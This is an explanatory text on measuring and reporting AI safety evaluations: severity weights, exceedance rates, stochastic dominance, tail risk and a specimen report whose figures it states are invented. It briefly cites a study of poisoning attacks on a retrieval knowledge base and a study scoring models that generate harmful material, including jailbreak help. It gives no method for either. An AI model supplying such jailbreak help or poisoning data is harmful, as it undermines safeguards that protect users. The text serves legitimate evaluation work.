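A developer that publishes a combined score can also publish the rankings that other weights produce. *Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing* (2026) did this for a score unrelated to harm, which measures how models adapt their style to a prompt. The same four models ranked highest under every version of the combined score, but the order of the top three depended on the weights. For hospital scores, *Composite measures of quality of health care* found that the method of combining measures substantially changed the rankings in some studies but made little difference in others.

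The value of a test like this depends on the range of weights it covers. *Evaluating LLM Safety Across Child Development Stages* (2025) randomly shifted its weights by up to 0.1 in 10,000 trials, and the order of its four models stayed the same in 94% of them. Those weights were for aspects of child development, and the test covered only small changes, whereas people who disagree about A and B may differ by a factor of 30 over how bad a high violation is.

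It also helps to calculate the largest effect the weights could have had. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) gave 150 test items weights of 3 for life safety, 2 for compliance and 1 for general matters. The weights add up to 386, an average of 2.57. Even if every error had been on a life-safety item, weighting would have multiplied the error rate by only 3/2.57, an increase of about 17%. The actual increase was about 4%. This is weak evidence that severity weights are unimportant, because these weights could hardly have had a large effect.

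Wu and colleagues chose 1, 8 and 24 partly because similar weights ranked the models in almost the same order. That makes the ranking less arbitrary, but it isn't evidence that severe harm is 24 times as bad as mild harm. Any ranking becomes stable once the top weight is large enough, because the lower levels no longer affect the order. Wu and colleagues also report the share of cases in which following a model's advice could cause severe harm, which ranged from 2.9% to 24.6% and doesn't depend on the weights.

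### Exceedance rates and dominance

A table of exceedance rates is a middle course between one score and a full list of violations. If the figures for A and B each came from a million independent responses, the table would be:

| Violations per million (95% interval) | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Low or worse | 300 (268–336) | 100 (82–122) |
| Medium or worse | 0 (0–4) | 100 (82–122) |
| High | 0 (0–4) | 100 (82–122) |

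A has the higher rate in the first row and B in the other two, so the choice between them depends on the weights. Sometimes no weights are necessary. If one model has a lower rate in at least one row and a higher rate in none, it is at least as good under any weights that rise with severity. This follows from writing the combined score as a sum of exceedance rates:

score = w₁ × P(low or worse) + (w₂ − w₁) × P(medium or worse) + (w₃ − w₂) × P(high).

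When the weights rise with severity, every multiplier is positive, so lowering any of the rates lowers the score. A model therefore scores better than another if at least one of its rates is lower and none is higher. Economists call this relationship first-order stochastic dominance, and *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models* (Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues, 2023) uses it to compare language models. The earlier filter that stopped 120 low violations cut the rate of violations from 200 to 80 per million and left the other two rows at 50 and 10. The filtered model is better under any such weights, even though the mean severity of its violations rose.

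Nitsure and colleagues also use second-order dominance, which identifies the option that anyone averse to risk would prefer. For severity grades, being averse to risk means that each step, from no violation to low, low to medium, and medium to high, adds at least as much weight as the one before. The high weight is therefore at least three times the low one. Under all such weights A is at least as good as B, and they tie only if the steps are equal. Someone who thinks the first step, breaking the policy at all, is the biggest could still prefer B.

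Chance can make one model appear to dominate another, especially in the row for high violations, where the counts are smallest. If one model had no high violations in a million responses and another had two, the difference could easily be due to chance. When Nitsure and colleagues test for dominance, they estimate the uncertainty with a bootstrap and adjust for the number of model pairs they compare.

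### Averages and the worst cases

Expected severity is an average over all responses, nearly all of which are harmless. Risk managers in finance often look at the bad end of the distribution instead. One measure they use, value at risk, is a percentile of that distribution. At the 99.9th percentile it cannot distinguish A from B, because fewer than one response in 1,000 is a violation and both therefore score zero.

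Tail value at risk is the average severity of all responses beyond the percentile. With weights of 1, 2 and 3, the worst 100 responses per million average 1 for A and 3 for B. The worst 300 per million average 1 for both, because B's figure then includes 200 responses without violations. A report that uses this measure therefore has to state how much of the tail it averages and which weights it uses. The exceedance rate for high violations requires neither a tail cutoff nor weights. The severity of the single worst response is a poor alternative because it tends to rise with sample size.

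When Nitsure and colleagues ranked models by how often each beat the others on eight measures, an older model called Flan-T5 came sixth. It came close to last in their rankings based on stochastic dominance, which take the size of a model's failures into account.

### A specimen report

The figures below are invented. They describe one month of a consumer chat service, with the same rates as the earlier example but a sample twice as large.

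| Line | Entry | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | One response | Comparing the rate with one per conversation or per user, which would usually be higher |
| Traffic covered | Random sample of 2,000,000 responses as users received them, after filtering; no business accounts, agents or software that calls the model directly | Applying the rate to other uses, or to what the model writes before filtering |
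| Policy and judge | Policy version 5 and judge version 3, unchanged all month | Mistaking a new rule or a new judge for a change in the model |
| Correction for judge errors | Judge flagged 2,350 responses; people confirmed 350; estimated total after adding missed violations, 400 | Taking the raw 1,175 flags per million as the violation rate |
| Violation rate | 200 per million (175–229) | Treating a small change next month as real |
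| Severity of violations | 75% low, 20% medium, 5% high (interval for high, 3–8%) | Assuming that all violations are equally bad |
| Exceedance rates | Low or worse, 200 per million (175–229); medium or worse, 50 (40–62); high, 10 (6–16) | Mistaking a fall in mild violations for a fall in severe ones |
| Results by segment | Long conversations (20% of responses): 500 per million, 35 of them high. Short conversations: 125 per million, 4 of them high | Applying the overall rate to every kind of use |
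| Smallest detectable rate | 1.6 per million; no catastrophic violations found | Reading "none found" as "none exist" |
| Combined score (optional) | 260 per million with weights 1, 2, 3; 1,550 with weights 1, 10, 100 | Thinking that the score involves no judgement about severity |

To correct the counts, people first read every flagged response and removed the false flags, leaving 255 low, 76 medium and 19 high violations. In an earlier check on 700 known violations, the judge caught 85% of the low ones and 95% of the medium and high ones. Dividing the confirmed counts by these shares to account for missed violations gives 300 low, 80 medium and 20 high, or 400 in all. The intervals allow for uncertainty about these shares and for users with several violations. They also assume that the judge performs as well on live traffic as it did on the known violations, which the developer should state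 beside the table.

Results can be segmented by subject as well as by conversation length. In *HarmProfile*, Ma, Wu and colleagues (2026) had 23 models generate harmful material and scored its harmfulness from 0 to 1. Grok-4.1-Fast scored 0.87 for help with jailbreaks (ways around a model's safety rules) and 0.35 for copyright, while GLM-5.1 scored 0.91 for financial scams and 0.47 for dehumanising content. One average per model would hide these differences. Each segment also needs its own interval, because a segment's rate can rest on very few violations, such as the roughly six behind the high-severity rate for short conversations in the specimen.

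The smallest detectable rate is the rule-of-three limit, adjusted for cases the judge misses. If the judge catches 95% of catastrophic violations, this rate is 3/(2,000,000 × 0.95), or 1.6 per million.
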